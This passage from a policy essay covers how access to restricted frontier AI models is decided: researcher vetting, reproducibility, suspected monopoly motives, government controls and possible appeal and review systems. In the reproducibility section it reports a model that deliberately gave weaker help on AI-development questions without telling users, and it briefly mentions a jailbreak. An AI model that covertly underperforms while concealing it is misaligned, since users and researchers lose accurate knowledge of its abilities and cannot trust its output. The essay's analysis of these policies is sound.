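Most programmes ask an organisation to vouch for its staff, so a freelance bug hunter or a scientist between jobs has fewer options, and often none for the riskiest work. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at CSET, told *TIME* that it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside US institutions. A reviewer in San Francisco can easily check a professor at Stanford but may know nothing about a good laboratory in Lahore.

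Some of the people affected accept the restrictions. James Diggans, who runs policy and biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told *TIME* that the limits on biology questions frustrated researchers but that he thought they were right.

AI researchers had a separate complaint about Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards on AI research. He accepted that a developer might need to know who its users are, but saw no other good reason to exclude them. Anthropic's offer of 10,000 free or discounted places in August partly addressed this, but left biologists and chemists with weaker models.

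### Results that other scientists cannot repeat

Scientists normally trust a result more once someone with no stake in it has repeated the work. A critic without access to the model cannot repeat it, and even a critic with access may unknowingly test something different from what the original researchers tested.

Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed at launch that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users who asked about cybersecurity or biology saw a notice that their request had gone to another model, but users who asked about AI development saw no notice. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could build systems for training AI would have mistaken the weakened answers for the limit of its ability, and anyone who repeated the test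 on Fable 5 would have seemed to confirm the result.

Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that they avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms. After a day of criticism, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

Visible rerouting avoids deceiving researchers, but it can still make comparisons between studies misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives Fable 200 biology questions and the safeguards send 40 to a weaker model. Fable answers 80% of its questions correctly and the weaker model 55%, for a combined score of 75%. A vetted laboratory that runs the same test without rerouting gets 80%. If the researcher did not report how many questions were rerouted, a reader might credit the laboratory with better methods.

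Nature's *Too dangerous to release* presents both the scientific case for openness and the security case for restriction. Researchers have long argued that science benefits when they can study AI models and build on them, but Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told the journal that giving everyone Mythos at once might help attackers first. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the model seemed to be a "big deal". Helen Toner, who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, expected more restrictions like Anthropic's. She also warned that governments might add controls like those on defence technology, which could limit who gets the most powerful software.

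How much science loses from restricted access depends on whether people can check a result without the model. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, uses this example to ask whether a golden age of research is opening only for some, since Alpöge has access to tools that a university mathematician lacks. That is a fair worry about who gets to make discoveries, but any mathematician can check this result, because the counterexample is a specific set of polynomials.

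Psychologists who use language models in their research are in a worse position, since the model's answers may be their data. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) want them to prioritise open models and standardise how they report their methods. The nonprofit developer Ai2 argues that reproducing a result also requires the data, code and training process behind the model. This is good advice for studying language models in general, but researchers can't find out what Mythos can do by testing an open model instead.

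Openness would not solve everything either. Karen Anderson, a professor at the University of Exeter, says some tools are now so complex that even their developers struggle to understand them (University of Exeter, *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand*).

Better record-keeping is an easier improvement. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices AI shaped. If they also noted the model version, the access level and every rerouted request, a reader could at least see why two laboratories got different answers.

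### Who benefits from choosing the users

A developer that chooses its users can favour its best customers or hold back its rivals. Esteve Almirall, a professor at the Spanish business school Esade, thinks Mythos suits a specialised business market because it is dangerous and probably expensive to run (*When AI stops being a tool and becomes infrastructure*, Esade). If he is right, Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to start with large companies even if it had seen no risk.

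The limits on AI research drew the sharpest accusations because they excluded Anthropic's competitors, among others. Jeremy Howard told his followers that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior", as Goldman reported.

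The membership of Glasswing is some evidence against the broader charge. Schneier's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* lists Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the first organisations with access, and Google, which sells a rival to Claude, was also a partner. Amazon later reported the jailbreak that led to the shutdown, so early access evidently did not keep it quiet. Any advantage may also be brief, since Schneier expected other leading models to be no more than a few months behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026).

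A government can also favour some organisations over others, and the first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June were all American. Officials would answer that they know things a company does not, as they claimed in the dispute over a South Korean telecommunications firm. That is an advantage, but outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was based on intelligence or politics. Axios reported that in June the administration began calling a security researcher a "radical Democrat" after Anthropic had asked that person to help assess Amazon's concerns. An independent researcher might reasonably wonder whether publicly disagreeing with officials could count against a later application.

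### RUSI's warning

Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote the RUSI commentary, describes these disputes as examples of what scholars call securitisation, in which officials or companies present an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group must handle it outside normal politics. She accepts that advanced AI deserves some of this attention, but objects that the small group then decides who may use the models, on terms that nobody else can see. She identifies three consequences.

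The first is fragmentation. Each company sets its own levels of access, so a tester whom OpenAI has approved still has to start again with Anthropic. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have. Governments add further rules, such as the classified threshold in President Trump's June order.

Exclusion, the second consequence Hurel describes, affects every country except the United States. She expects allies to build their own models, as a British coalition that includes the arms company BAE Systems plans to do. She expects poorer countries to rely more on open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model. Fortune (2026) made a similar prediction when the export order took effect, since no government can switch off a model that users have downloaded.

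Finally, she warns of capture. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone with the US government and has little power to refuse. The company may not want to refuse either, because being a trusted partner can help it win government contracts.

Exclusion has the best evidence of the three. BNP Paribas and Mistral are an example, although Mistral's earlier work suggests that Europe would have wanted its own tools anyway. Capture is much harder to establish. Anthropic made its commitments to the government just as the export controls ended, but it was already working with government testers and might have made some of those commitments without pressure.

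### Comparing four possible deciders

| | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Knows the model best, but lacks secret intelligence | Sells to some applicants and competes with others | Mostly to its own policies and contracts | Fast; Anthropic aims for two days in its lowest tier |
| **Government agency** | Knows about hostile states; may know less about the model | May favour allies or punish critics | To legislators and courts, though export law limits both | Closed Mythos 5 in an afternoon; took two weeks to begin reopening it |
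| **Independent body** | Depends on its staff and on what developers show it | Small if its funding is secure | Depends on its charter | Slow to set up |
| **Shared industry standard** | Pools what several developers know | Large companies may write rules that suit them | Outsiders can compare decisions with the published rules | Slow to agree, quick to apply |

Someone still has to apply a shared standard, so it can only complement the other three options. Toh and Jain combine it with independent certification. They want national AI institutes to assign access levels and an international body to publish the criteria and required evidence, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet. The comparison is a little optimistic, because computer networks must follow common rules to exchange data, while an AI company can run a good access programme that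 no other company recognises.

The companies accept a role for government but want limits on it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Sam Altman similarly objected to the government picking OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6.

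Anthropic's proposal would have helped the company in June, but it covers when a government may block a model, not who may use a restricted one. Even if Anthropic got the fairest possible hearing with the Commerce Department, a French bank could still not know how to get access.

Dividing the work looks better than giving it all to one organization. A developer can handle routine applications quickly, and a government can check for links to hostile states in the few cases that need it. An independent body could hear complaints about both. Because standards bodies are slow, Hurel proposes agreeing on a common vocabulary and minimum disclosures now and leaving formal standards until later.

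### Would the proposed remedies have helped?

Published criteria would have helped the European banks most, because in April they knew only that Anthropic was carrying out checks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published requirements for their cybersecurity programmes, and OpenAI has also done so for biology, but the Commerce Department never explained how it chose the organisations that got Mythos 5 in June. Publishing criteria does show impostors what they need to fake, so Anthropic is wise to require credentials from outside organisations for its upper tiers.

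Refused applicants also need to know why. OpenAI's support staff cannot explain the checks behind a failed identity verification, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct. Officials could not safely tell a suspected front for a weapons programme how they had spotted it, but whoever decides could still give the general ground for refusal, such as identity, location, security or purpose, without revealing the evidence.

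None of the companies' programmes has a published process for appealing a refusal. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can only reapply, and appeals against the Commerce Department's export decisions go to an official in the same department. An appeal would be more useful if it were decided by someone who had no part in the first decision. It would not have helped CISA, which nobody had formally rejected.

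The best working model of independent review is still IBBIS, where an expert committee decides who sees Microsoft's sensitive biosecurity data. Anthropic and the US government jointly review access to Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier, but the government has interests of its own. A committee could not examine every application to a programme with thousands of members, but it could audit a sample. By checking 100 randomly chosen refusals, it could estimate the share that were mistaken to within about ten percentage points.

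Reserved places would help academics and foreign partners, who tend to be left out when reviewers start with the largest American companies. Anthropic's 10,000 academic places come closest to this, but they don't include Mythos, and no programme has announced a quota for foreign institutions. A reviewer with a quota to fill may lower the standard, however. It would be safer to reserve reviewers' time for these applicants, so that a university in Nairobi gets a decision as quickly as a bank in New York and is held to the same standard.

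Expiry dates could apply to a user's access or to the restriction itself. The June order caps the government's early access at 30 days, and Hurel asks whether a cyber review needs that long or whether 30 days was merely what the two sides could agree on. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no end date, and Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon only "for now", so outsiders could not plan around either restriction. IBBIS has a better rule, which allows material to be released once the risk has fallen.

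Letting a restriction expire automatically would be reckless for biology, where the danger may not fall. A fixed review date is safer, and the restriction should continue only if whoever decides publishes the reasons. For cybersecurity models, six months would be a sensible interval, because open-weight models have recently taken about that long to catch up.
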